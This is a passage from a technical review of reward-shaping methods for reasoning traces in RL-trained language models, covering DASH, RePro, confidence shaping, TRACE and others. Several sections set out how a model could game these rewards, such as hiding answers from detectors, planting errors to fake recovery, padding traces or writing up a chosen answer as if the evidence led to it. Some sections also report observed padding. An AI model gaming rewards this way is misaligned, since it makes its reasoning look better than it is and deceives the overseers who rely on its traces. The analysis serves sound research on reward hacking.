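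DASH, short for drift-aware advantage shaping, cuts each rollout into segments at its commitments. If A is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage, a token's new advantage depends on how its segment ends:

correct commitment: +|A| · α₊ · d

wrong commitment: −|A| · α₋ · w

Lee and colleagues set both α values to 1 when they combined DASH with GRPO. The factor d shrinks when the model keeps confirming the same correct answer, and w grows from 1 to as much as 3 over a wrong segment. Text before the first commitment follows separate rules. It keeps the normal advantage in a correct rollout, gets a weak positive advantage in a rollout that drifted, and gets zero advantage in a rollout that never reached the right answer.

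Suppose a rollout with an advantage of −0.8 reaches the right answer, 279, confirms it once and then changes it to 281.

| Part of the rollout | Plain GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the first "279" | −0.8 | +0.08 |
| Recheck that ends in "279" again | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Further doubts that end in "281" | −0.8 | −0.8, growing to −2.4 |

The last row shows the case the method is meant to handle. In the second row, the redundant recheck oddly gets ten times as much credit as the reasoning that solved the problem. The published formulas reduce d only from the second confirmation onward, and they treat the solution as neutral text.

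DASH also gives drifted rollouts partial credit before it calculates advantages:

r = r_incorrect + δ · (1 − L_after / L_total)

Here L_after is the length of the text after the drift, L_total is the length of the rollout, and δ sets the size of the credit. The credit matters most when every rollout in a group fails, because DASH would otherwise have nothing to redistribute. If only one rollout in a failed group of 16 drifted, its advantage under GRPO becomes +3.9 regardless of δ, because the size of any small bonus cancels out.

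### Does DASH beat a reward for brevity?

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on 16,500 mathematics problems. They compared DASH with GRPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or adjust for response length), and a brevity bonus that gives shorter correct rollouts more reward.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
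| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH's average was 0.5 points higher than GRPO's, 0.6 higher than the brevity bonus's, and 1.3 higher than Dr. GRPO's. About one point of the gain over Dr. GRPO comes from MinervaMath, where each model had only one attempt per problem. On two other open models, adding DASH to GRPO raised the average by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

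The paper's AIME 2025 results are inconsistent. According to the text, DASH gains 4.7 points over the untrained model, which would mean a score of 50.8%, and achieves the best result on that benchmark. In the results table, DASH scores 47.2% and 47.5%, and Dr. GRPO without DASH has the best score, 50.3%.

The ablations raise doubts about segment-level credit. When Lee and colleagues removed the partial credit for drifted rollouts, the average fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the untrained model. It fell to 55.3% without the growing penalty in wrong segments, to 56.7% without the special treatment of text before the first commitment, and to 56.8% without the shrinking credit for repeated confirmation. As with ESPO, every reduced version scored below the plain algorithm, so either the parts work only together or differences of this size are mostly noise.

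Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, DASH reduced abandoned approaches by 41% and hedging by 14%, while the length of the traces stayed almost the same. Expressions of contradiction, such as "that can't be right", rose by 13%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as productive error-checking because accuracy improved on three of the four benchmarks. On AIME 2025, however, these expressions rose by a third and accuracy fell.

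### Keeping the answer out of sight

DASH detects only answers that match its text patterns. A model could work out an answer, go back and forth over it in wording the patterns miss, and state it in a recognisable form only at the end. If that answer were wrong, DASH would treat the whole trace as text before the first commitment in a rollout that never reached the right answer, and would not give it the negative advantage it would get under plain GRPO.

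The model might not learn to exploit this loophole quickly, because DASH credits each segment separately, so a later penalty never changes the credit for the first commitment. But DASH does penalise the wording of later wrong commitments, which could teach the model to avoid such wording in general. Lee and colleagues don't test whether trained models commit later or less often.

Reportedly, models trained with DASH often recover well after a wrong intermediate answer, but a model would also raise this measure of recovery by planting wrong answers, since it can easily correct a mistake it chose to make. The rules neither reward nor penalise a planted first answer if the rollout ends correctly.

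### RePro and the probability of the right answer

A measure based on the model's probabilities doesn't depend on when the model states an answer. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning trace to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. Each step should bring the model closer to the answer, and a model that overthinks resembles an optimiser that oscillates around a poor solution.

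Nobody can observe the quantity that a model's reasoning supposedly optimises, so RePro uses a substitute, or surrogate objective. At a given point in the trace, the system appends the correct answer and reads how probable the model finds it:

J = (log P(a₁) + log P(a₂) + … + log P(aₙ)) / n

The terms a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the correct answer. J is 0 if the model gives the answer a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. Liu and colleagues support this choice with four correct traces on one AIME problem. The probability of the answer tended to rise over the course of each trace.

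RePro calculates two scores from J. The magnitude score measures how far the model has come since J₀, the value before any reasoning:

magnitude = 1 − tanh(J / J₀)

If J₀ is −2 and J has risen to −0.5, the score is 1 − tanh(0.25), or about 0.76. If J had stayed at −2, the score would be 0.24. The paper's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the score would then exceed its stated maximum of 1 and fall as the answer became more likely.

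The stability score measures how steadily J rises. It takes every pair of measurements and, when there are no ties, equals the share in which the later value is higher. The values −2, −1, −1.5 and −0.5 form six pairs, and only −1 followed by −1.5 is in the wrong order, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. RePro combines the two scores:

S = (1 − w) · magnitude + w · stability

With w at 0.5, the example gives an S of about 0.79.

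Measuring S at every token would take too much compute, so RePro splits the trace at blank lines and selects the ten segments whose first word the model was least certain about. The reward for each selected segment is the change in S since the previous one, and a token's credit is the sum of the normalised changes from its segment onward. RePro multiplies this sum by 0.1 and adds the result to the outcome advantage. Because the changes are normalised before they are weighted, the weight of 0.1 doesn't cancel out, whereas it would for a bonus added to the reward.

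In one worked example, a step where the model notices that trial and error isn't working receives −0.060, and one that begins "Wait, that can't be" receives −0.113. Steps that state the solution receive 0.053 and 0.092. Tokens also receive credit for later progress, so a step that expresses doubt can still end up with positive credit if it leads to progress. However, normalisation subtracts the average change in S. Since S normally rises, a segment that leaves it unchanged counts against the trace. This may be one reason RePro shortens traces.

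### Fewer tokens without the usual loss of accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with methods that limit or penalise length.

| Method | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 12,367 | 32.9% | 25.3% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
| Starting model | 10,089 | 30.6% | 24.8% | 84.4% | 32.7% |
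| ThinkPrune | 8,376 | 31.7% | 20.0% | 84.5% | 33.2% |
| GRPO with RePro | 6,558 | 36.0% | 26.5% | 87.1% | 37.0% |
| L1-Max | 6,249 | 26.7% | 17.9% | 85.3% | 34.1% |
| Laser-D | 5,713 | 27.1% | 17.5% | 85.0% | 34.2% |

RePro used about half as many tokens as plain GRPO and scored higher on all four benchmarks. L1-Max and Laser-D used slightly fewer tokens than RePro but scored about nine points lower on AIME 2024. These results are much better evidence than DASH's that a progress signal can do something a length penalty can't.

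RePro's advantage was smaller or absent for other models. Qwen3-8B gained 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 0.6 on AIME 2025. When Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning, RePro scored 21.0% on AIME 2024 and 16.7% on AIME 2025, below plain GRPO's 23.5% and 19.1%. They nevertheless claim in the paper's text that RePro leads on AIME 2025.

Some of the other figures are also unreliable. The main results table lists identical scores on all seven benchmarks for one RePro run and a different baseline, which looks like a copying error. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the same version of RePro scores 65.4% in one table and 55.4% in another. Plain GRPO scored 62.5%, so RePro was either 2.9 points better or 7.1 points worse.

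In Liu and colleagues' ablations, every value of w tested beat plain GRPO on average, and performance was slightly better when the magnitude score counted for more. Changing the weight of 0.1 made little difference. Measuring at 30 segments instead of 10 raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 36.0% to 36.9% but required more computation.

### Ways to look steady

The stability score depends only on the order of the measurements, so a rise from 80% to 86% in small steps counts as much as a rise from 1% to 86%. A model that already knows the answer could therefore raise its score by sounding slightly more certain in each paragraph. It could also leave out approaches that might fail, since these usually lower J for a while. Both changes would make the trace look more orderly without improving the reasoning.

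The wording around a measurement could also affect the result. Text such as "so the answer must be" makes almost any answer more likely to come next, including the correct one. How much a model could gain from this depends on what text the system inserts before the answer.

There is less incentive to plant an error, because doing so first lowers S and then raises it, as in potential-based shaping. The out-of-order measurements also keep the stability score down afterwards.

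Liu and colleagues analyse token use, backtracking and the variety of the model's output, but they don't test for these strategies. They found much less backtracking with RePro than with plain GRPO and interpret this as less wasted reasoning. But they identified backtracking with a prompt for finding *beneficial* behaviours, which defines it as revising an approach after finding an error or dead end. RePro may therefore have removed productive recoveries along with confusion cycles, or taught the model to leave both out of the trace.

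### Confidence that comes too early

A model can also fail by settling on an answer at the start and spending the rest of the trace justifying it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure this by cutting a finished trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each cut, they ask the model several times for its final answer and record how often it matches the answer at the end of the full trace. They call the model's confidence progressive if agreement rises along the trace, and premature if agreement is high from the start.

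Traces were automatically classified as premature if the rank correlation between agreement and position was below 0.4. OpenAI's o3-mini then searched the traces of two 32-billion-parameter models for logical flaws. One trace included the argument that committing murder doesn't prevent someone from going to jail, but the model then chose "go to jail" as the thing murder would prevent.

| Benchmark | Flaws per premature trace | Flaws per progressive trace |
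|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The relationship is strong on CommonsenseQA and weak on GPQA and MuSR. Among correct CommonsenseQA traces, with the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5% of the premature ones contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the progressive ones, so wrong answers don't fully explain the relationship. But Gai and colleagues compare traces from different questions, and differences between the questions could still explain the gap. Rank correlation also measures only the order of confidence values, so traces whose confidence stays low throughout or swings up and down count as premature too.

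### What an interrupted answer measures

A model forced to answer midway through its reasoning may give an answer it hasn't settled on. For example, 12 might be its most likely answer from the start, and it might then derive 12 properly. Its forced answers would match the final one wherever the trace was cut off, so the trace would count as premature even though the derivation was sound. This may be the normal case on easy questions.

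The interruption can also make confidence look too low. A model cut off mid-calculation may guess, or fail to put what it has worked out into the required format. With five options, a pure guess would match the final answer about one time in five.

Gai and colleagues don't test how much the interruption itself changes the measurement. They could have varied the wording of the request, or compared the forced answers with a detector that reads the model's hidden states. One of their experiments suggests that an unfamiliar format can make a model perform worse. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, some training runs produced models that skipped the reasoning and wrote only an equation. When a prompt made one of these models explain itself, it solved 59% of 100 problems and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A model that normally wrote out its reasoning solved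 98%, with two flaws. Forcing a model that normally reasons first to answer immediately could disrupt it in a similar way.

### Rewarding a later rise in confidence

For training, Gai and colleagues cut each trace at six points and check the forced answers against the correct answer. If c is the share of correct answers at each point, progressive confidence shaping changes the rollout's advantage to

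A_new = A − η · (0.5·c₀ + 0.3·c₂₀ + 0.1·c₄₀ − 0.1·c₆₀ − 0.3·c₈₀ − 0.5·c₁₀₀)

The subscripts are percentages of the trace, and η sets the strength. On some tasks, the system reads the probability of the correct answer directly instead of sampling several answers. The table shows how the formula affects different traces when η is 1.

| Forced answers along the trace | c at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% | Change in advantage |
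|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Never right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| Sudden jump at 20% | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.50 |
| Sudden jump at 60% | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90 |
| Right only at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.50 |
| Right, then misled, then right again | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.40 |
| Right early, then wrong | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.40 |

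Gai and colleagues describe the goal as gradual growth, but the formula scores a sudden jump just after the middle of the trace higher than a steady rise. It also gives the same score to a trace where the correct answer is likely throughout and one where it never becomes likely.

The largest early weight, on c₀, has almost no effect on what the model learns. At 0% the trace is still empty, so c₀ is the same for every rollout on a problem, apart from chance. Training can therefore only favour rollouts whose text makes the right answer available later, and can't penalise a rollout for the answer the model would have given before writing it.

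### Large and small gains

The largest improvement came on hard Countdown problems, with four numbers up to 30 and a target up to 100. Qwen2.5-3B solved 61.1% on the first attempt with confidence shaping and 19.1% with plain GRPO. Part of the gain could come from partial credit, since a rollout that reaches the right answer late and then loses it still gets some reward. To remove this effect, Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to rollouts that ended correctly, and the gain over plain GRPO was still 24 points.

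The large effect of the shaping is surprising because η was only 0.01 in this setting. The shaping could change an advantage by at most 0.009, whereas ordinary GRPO advantages are usually around 1. Such a small term can matter in groups where all rollouts have the same outcome. But the plain GRPO run may also have gone unusually badly. It solved only 24.0% of problems even with 128 attempts at each, which suggests that it kept producing nearly the same outputs. The plain GRPO baseline for this task is about 30% in an appendix. On easier Countdown problems, shaping raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%.

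Gai and colleagues found smaller gains on other benchmarks. On multiple-choice science questions, three Qwen3 models improved by 2.9 to 5.8 points. On 500 hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 32.2% to 35.1%. A smaller model solved 43.3% of AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 36.7% for plain GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. The gain on HMMT, another 30-problem competition, was also two problems, and Gai and colleagues had used HMMT scores to choose which version of the model to evaluate.

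They don't compare the method with a length penalty, so it remains unclear whether a simpler change to training would have produced similar gains.

They report that premature confidence also fell, with the average of the bracketed term in the formula dropping from −0.018 to −0.298 on hard Countdown. Some of this drop follows from higher accuracy, because rollouts that never find the answer score 0, just like rollouts that know it from the start. If all failed rollouts scored 0, the average among successful ones would have fallen from about −0.09 to −0.49, so the timing probably changed too.

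### Padding and false doubts

Hiding an answer from this method is harder than from DASH, because the system interrupts the model and prompts it for the answer. Leaving out the phrase "the answer is 12" doesn't hide the answer if the model outputs 12 when interrupted. To hide it, the model has to write text from which it can't yet give the answer.

A model could increase its bonus by padding the trace. The forced answers are taken at fixed percentages of the trace, so a model that normally reaches the answer a fifth of the way through could restate the problem at length first and reach it just after the middle. With η at 1, this would raise its bonus from 0.50 to 0.90. A model that knows the answer immediately could argue for a wrong option early on, so that the forced answers are wrong, and then return to the right one. This needless detour would look like a productive recovery and earn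 a bonus of 0.40, while a direct and correct trace would earn none.

Gai and colleagues don't test for either strategy. They do show that logical flaws became less common, even in traces that reached correct answers. On hard Countdown problems, the share of these traces with a flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. This makes it less likely that the model learned to write confusing text. However, the auditor looked for errors in logic and arithmetic, so it would not have flagged a long restatement of the problem.

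They also added misleading hints to mathematics problems and checked whether the traces mentioned them. The share of traces mentioning the hints rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on harder arithmetic problems. They interpret this as a sign that the traces reflect the model's decisions more faithfully. The increase shows that the trained model mentions outside influences somewhat more often, but not when it settled on its answer.

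### Cutting what follows a verified answer

Dynamic rollout editing trains the model to stop soon after the answer becomes available, whereas confidence shaping gives its highest bonus to traces that continue for some time after that point. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, find the first sentence at which software can extract a correct answer from the trace, then look for the earliest safe place to end the reasoning. They remove the rest, have the model write its final response from there and put the edited rollout into the same GRPO group as the original. A verified edit scores 1, an unedited correct rollout 0 and a wrong one −1. The method doesn't penalize the original for the part it shares with the edit, so training discourages only what follows the cut.

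They blame GRPO because, among rollouts on the same problem, successful ones returned to their answer more often than failed ones, so rewarding success also rewards the extra checking. This seems to conflict with the DASH analysis, in which Lee and colleagues found more repeated arithmetic in wrong traces. But that analysis compared traces across problems and measured a different behaviour, so the findings could both be true. The comparison within a problem is more relevant to GRPO.

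Across five benchmarks, editing cut the reasoning tokens of three Qwen3 models by 22–28%. Average accuracy was 0.7–1.1 points higher than with plain GRPO and 0.7–1.8 points higher than with GRPO plus a length penalty. The length penalty saved only 2–6% of tokens. But every form of training lowered the largest model's accuracy, and editing left it one point below the original.

A model could get around the editing by doing all its redundant rechecking before it writes the answer in a form the software can extract. Wei and colleagues didn't set out to test for this, but they measured the length of the reasoning before and after the first verifiable answer on selected AIME 2024 problems. Most of the reduction came after the answer. If the model had simply moved its checks earlier, the part before the answer should have become longer, but it didn't.

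## Rewarding visible features of the text, and how models game them

RePro and confidence shaping need a known answer and extra computation at several points in the trace. Counting tokens, matching repeated phrases or labelling sentences by type often takes less computation and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But a model can produce the rewarded features without reasoning any better.

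### A reward that depends on length

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopted length rewards because ordinary training had become unstable. They had first used PPO to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The traces grew until many no longer fitted in the 16,000-token window, and accuracy collapsed.

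Their Cosine Reward depends on both correctness and length:

r(L) = r_end + ½ · (r_start − r_end) · (1 + cos(π · L / L_max))

Here L is the length of the rollout, L_max is the limit of 14,336 tokens, and r_start and r_end are the rewards at length zero and at the limit. For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1 as L grows, which favours short solutions. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, so that the model keeps thinking when it is unlikely to be right. A rollout that reaches the limit gets −10.

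| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

Length and training accuracy were much steadier with this reward. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.9% on four benchmarks after 80 steps, compared with 45.1% when the reward depended only on correctness.

The formula also rewards empty text. Suppose a model adds words that leave its chance of success, p, unchanged. The two curves have the same shape, but the one for wrong answers is ten times as tall, so padding raises the average reward whenever 10 · (1 − p) is greater than p, which is true for any p below about 91%. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, padding a rollout from 25% to 75% of the limit raises the average reward from −5.4 to −0.7.

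With enough training, the 8-billion-parameter model began to do this. Yang and colleagues found that it lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself, and that it explored fewer alternatives, judging by how often it wrote "alternatively,". The pressure towards length was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic. In another run, longer correct answers earned higher rewards, and length grew explosively.

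### Charging for repetition

Yang and colleagues responded by penalizing repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Software slides a window of 40 tokens along the trace. If the same 40 tokens have appeared before, every token in the window gets a penalty of 0.05. The software penalizes each token only once, so copying a passage of 100 tokens brings a total penalty of 5.

The repetition penalty applies to the repeated tokens and has a discount factor of 0.99, while the correctness reward has a discount factor of 1. A token 500 tokens before the repetition therefore receives less than 1% of the full penalty. This limits the problem Zou and colleagues described, in which a useless ending causes training to discourage the good steps before it.

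In the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty shortened the traces and improved benchmark scores. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference to the average score (46.8% compared with 46.9%), possibly because that model had not started repeating itself within 80 steps.

The evidence for keeping the penalty local is weaker than the paper suggests. With the correctness factor held at 1, average accuracy on the four benchmarks was 30.2% with a repetition factor of 1 (no discounting), 31.3% with 0.999, and 29.9% with 0.99. Most of the other runs used 0.99, which did slightly worse than no discounting.

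A model can also easily avoid an exact match over 40 tokens by changing one word in every 40. The LoopBench study found that models repeat ideas in different words before they repeat text verbatim, and this penalty would miss that earlier stage. However, the traces became shorter, which suggests that the model didn't simply switch to paraphrasing, since that should have kept them long.

### Repetition that was really checking

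N-gram detection worked less well for Microsoft's rStar2-Agent, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes and runs Python code while solving mathematics problems. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a trace diagnostic to select rollouts, without changing the reward. They generate 32 rollouts for each problem and train on 16. They choose half of the wrong rollouts at random, and half of the correct ones by favouring those with few failed tool calls and clean formatting. The share of failed calls in correct rollouts levelled off at about 10% with plain GRPO but kept falling with this selection.

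They then tried to make correct rollouts with repeated n-grams less likely to be selected. Reasoning scores and average response length both got worse. When they read the rollouts that the filter had marked down, they found that it could not reliably separate useless repetition from legitimate checking. For example, a model might run nearly the same code twice with different inputs to verify a result, and the filter would count this as repetition. They stopped using the filter. They give no figures, and they present this as a lesson from one project rather than proof that the method can't work.

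The teams' results may differ because they applied their detectors to different sets of rollouts. The padding that Yang and colleagues saw came mainly on hard questions, where the model was often wrong. Shang and colleagues filtered only correct rollouts, in which a repeated passage is more likely to be the model checking its work. Code is also repetitive, because two calls to the same function share most of their tokens.

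Their other negative result concerns rollouts that exceed the length limit. The DAPO paper had suggested excluding these from the update, because penalizing them could discourage sound reasoning merely for being long. When Shang and colleagues tried this, it brought no benefit and the share of overlong rollouts rose. They suspect that many of these rollouts were repetitive and that the model kept producing them because it received no negative feedback.

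They therefore kept overlong rollouts in the update with what they call a negative reward. Their published reward is always 0 or 1, so they probably mean a reward of 0. GRPO turns this into a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds. In the first training stage, which had an 8,000-token limit, the share of overlong rollouts rose above 10% several times, and the model soon adjusted each time.

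Selecting rollouts by a diagnostic can still teach the model to game it, because only selected rollouts can be reinforced. The score for tool errors is the share of calls that fail. A correct rollout with one failure in two calls scores 0.5. Adding eight trivial calls that succeed would lower the score to 0.1 and make the rollout about five times as likely to be selected. Shang and colleagues found that selection made responses shorter, which suggests that the model didn't learn to add trivial calls much.

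### Scoring the shape of an argument

Rewarding a trace's structure is meant to track good reasoning more closely than rewarding its length. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) bases its reward on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. (TRACES is the step-tagging method discussed earlier.) A small classifier labels each sentence of the trace as a claim, data, a warrant (the link from data to claim), backing for the warrant, a qualifier or a rebuttal. Two more labels, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. A sentence can have several labels or none. Measured against human labels, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 out of 1.

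The score has two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 · V + 0.3 · C

V is the average validity of the sentences. A plain claim or piece of backing gets 1, a hedged claim gets 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors or qualifies gets 0. C measures the transitions between sentences:

C = ½ · ((good − bad) / total + 1)

The scheme counts a move from backing to a claim as good, for example, and a move from one monitoring sentence to another as bad. It therefore roughly captures both patterns that trace rewards are meant to address. Repeated monitoring resembles a confusion cycle. Monitoring followed by a claim counts as good, and Kim and Yang call it productive self-correction.

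But the correction still lowers the score. Ten sentences that alternate between claims and backing score 1. If the model adds "Wait, I need to be more careful" after one of the claims and then continues with backing, V falls to 10/11 and C to 0.95, and the score drops to 0.92. The monitoring sentence gets a zero, and the good transition doesn't make up for it.

Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between average TRACE scores and accuracy, across seven models and 39 benchmarks. They chose the lists of good and bad transitions by trying many combinations and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, so the figure is probably too high. The correlation is also between averages for whole benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the score can rank several attempts at one problem, as GRPO requires.

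For training, they used GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with groups of four and problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The reward was

R = 2 · correct + TRACE + (2/π) · arctan(0.2 · N)

where N is the number of sentences. The last term discourages very short traces.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
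| Correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The two-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be sampling error, but the gain of nearly seven points on GSM8K is too large for that, since its test set has more than 1,300 problems.

Kim and Yang claim that TRACE improves GSM8K results over accuracy-only training, but the gain is hard to interpret because their comparison run also rewarded length. If the model solves about 75% of training problems, all four answers will be correct in at least 31% of groups, and in those groups the baseline run trained on length alone. Adding TRACE diluted the length reward, so part of the improvement may come from weakening a harmful signal. A run that rewarded only correctness would show how much.

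They looked for gaming and describe what they saw without giving figures. When TRACE was the only reward, traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. The formula encourages this because both parts are averages, so two sentences can earn full marks. When they added the length reward, the model wrote well-structured arguments that were factually irrelevant. They report that adding the reward for correctness reduced both problems. The first two runs are unusually direct evidence that a model can score well on structure with empty text.

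### Paying for reflection in writing

Essays and reports have no correct answer to check, so the outcome reward also has to come from a judge. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models rarely verify their work or backtrack in their traces when the task is writing. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples in which a writer model revises its draft after criticism, then used PPO with a reward for reflection.

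One language model compares the finished text with a strong reference text. The answer reward is 1 if the new text is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. A language model also extracts every passage in the trace where the writer identifies a problem and proposes a solution. Such a passage earns +1 if the problem is real, the proposed revision meets the task's criteria and the final text carries it out. Otherwise it earns −1. The process reward is the average over all such passages, and it counts only if the answer reward is above 0:

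R = α · R_answer + (1 − α) · R_process

This comes close to rewarding productive recovery, since the model is rewarded only for passages in which it finds a flaw and fixes it, although no stretch of confusion has to come first. A model could also plant errors in a new way, by putting an obvious flaw in its first draft, then pointing it out and repairing it. Comparing the quality of first drafts before and after training would show whether this happens.

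The condition on the answer reward is meant to prevent gaming, but it can give a worse text a higher reward. With α at 0.5, a text that ties with the reference but contains only poor reflections earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while a text that loses to the reference earns 0. This happens for any α below two-thirds. A bonus that never fell below zero would avoid the problem.

The score on WritingBench was 83.80 with the reflection reward and 82.22 with the answer reward alone. On DiscoX, a translation benchmark, accuracy rose from 23.16 to 23.50 while fluency and appropriateness fell slightly. Traces also became 20% shorter, which Liu and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant reflections. The model could also have learned to reflect only when a fix was easy.

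The reflection-quality score rose from 0.660 to 0.805 on WritingBench, but this doesn't establish that the reflection became more meaningful. The score uses the same three criteria as the reward, so a model that had learned to satisfy them without meaningful reflection would also score well.

### Evidence before explanation

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, kept several of their measurements out of the reward. They study abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence, as in a medical diagnosis. Their reward is the plain average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

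R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

A judge model lists the details in the question, and the coverage score is the share of those details that the trace addresses. The direction score is 1 if the trace reasons from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it does both.

Salimi and colleagues trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. They report that CEDAR-GRPO beat GRPO with a correctness reward alone for every model on every task, by 2.7 points on average. Since the judge's preferences can't affect accuracy on those tasks, this is better evidence of real improvement than a higher reward would be.

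Before training, they screened candidate measurements and chose coverage and direction partly because verbosity and hedging were less likely to raise them. A model could still raise coverage by mentioning each detail mechanically. Direction depends on how the text presents the reasoning, so a model could choose an explanation first and then write up the evidence as if it had led there. The trace would then be less informative to an overseer.

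One of their examples shows how much the reward can change while the answer stays the same. At step 48 of training, the model reached the correct answer, but its trace addressed none of the three details in the question. At step 1,018, the model reached the same answer, and its trace addressed all three in the preferred order and earned the maximum reward. The model may have improved its reasoning or learned to present it better.

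The measurements kept out of the reward are meant to help decide between these possibilities. In the one model analysed, coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9% and direction from 0.21 to 0.60, as expected, since both were rewarded. Five other measures also rose, including how often the model considered alternatives, ruled out rivals, backtracked and expressed uncertainty. Training did not directly reward faking these. But Nyandwi and colleagues found that, among traces for the same question, expressed uncertainty makes almost no difference to accuracy, so more of it isn't necessarily an improvement. The judge may also have preferred traces that sounded careful, which would have rewarded some of these features indirectly.

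### How gaming develops over training

Gaming often appears late. Early in training, many changes that raise the proxy (the score used in place of the real goal) also improve accuracy. For example, a model that stops too soon becomes more accurate by writing more, because it can finish the calculation. Once those improvements run out, padding may be the easiest way to raise the score. The length reward followed this pattern, steadying training at first and producing repetition only with more compute.

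In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically and derive a rule for stopping training in time. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy is then a point in a region with flat boundaries, because some combinations of frequencies are impossible. The average true reward rises at a constant rate in one direction, and the average proxy reward does the same in a direction at some angle θ to the first.

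Away from the walls, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. When training reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall instead. This still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the latest step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, its angle with the true reward's direction is φ + θ. The step is certain to do no harm only if this sum is at most 90°, so the rule is to halt when

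φ > 90° − θ

If θ is 30°, for example, the developer halts training once φ exceeds 60°. At that point the proxy rises only half as fast as it would if training could move straight in its direction. If the proxy is worse and θ is 60°, the limit falls to 30°, and training may have to stop at the first wall. Because the rule stops training as soon as harm becomes possible, it may give up real improvements.

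The developer must know an upper limit for θ before training starts, and nobody has one for trace diagnostics. A correlation with accuracy, such as the 0.74 for TRACE, can't replace this limit, because it describes traces from existing models and θ has to cover everything a model could learn to write. The space of possible traces is also far too large for this calculation, and the reward's direction doesn't stay fixed because GRPO rescales it.

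In mathematics, the developer can use a simpler test: measure accuracy on held-out problems and halt training if it falls while the trace score keeps rising. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove gaming. Shang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, but they still stopped after 510 steps because further training made both the reward and the model collapse. Accuracy also can't reveal gaming that doesn't change the answers, such as when the model adds a tidy argument to a solution it has already found.

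### Gates, caps and diagnostics kept out of training

The most common countermeasure is a gate, which grants the bonus only when the answer is correct. The failed runs with TRACE show why an outcome signal is needed. A designer can also supply that signal without a gate, by making the reward for correctness so large that no wrong answer, however well presented, scores higher than a correct one. The table compares the extremes under each reward, leaving out repetition penalties and rollouts that reach the length limit.

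| Reward | Highest for a failure | Lowest for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine Reward | Just under 0 | Just over 1 |
| TRACE with correctness and length | Just under 2 | Just over 2 |
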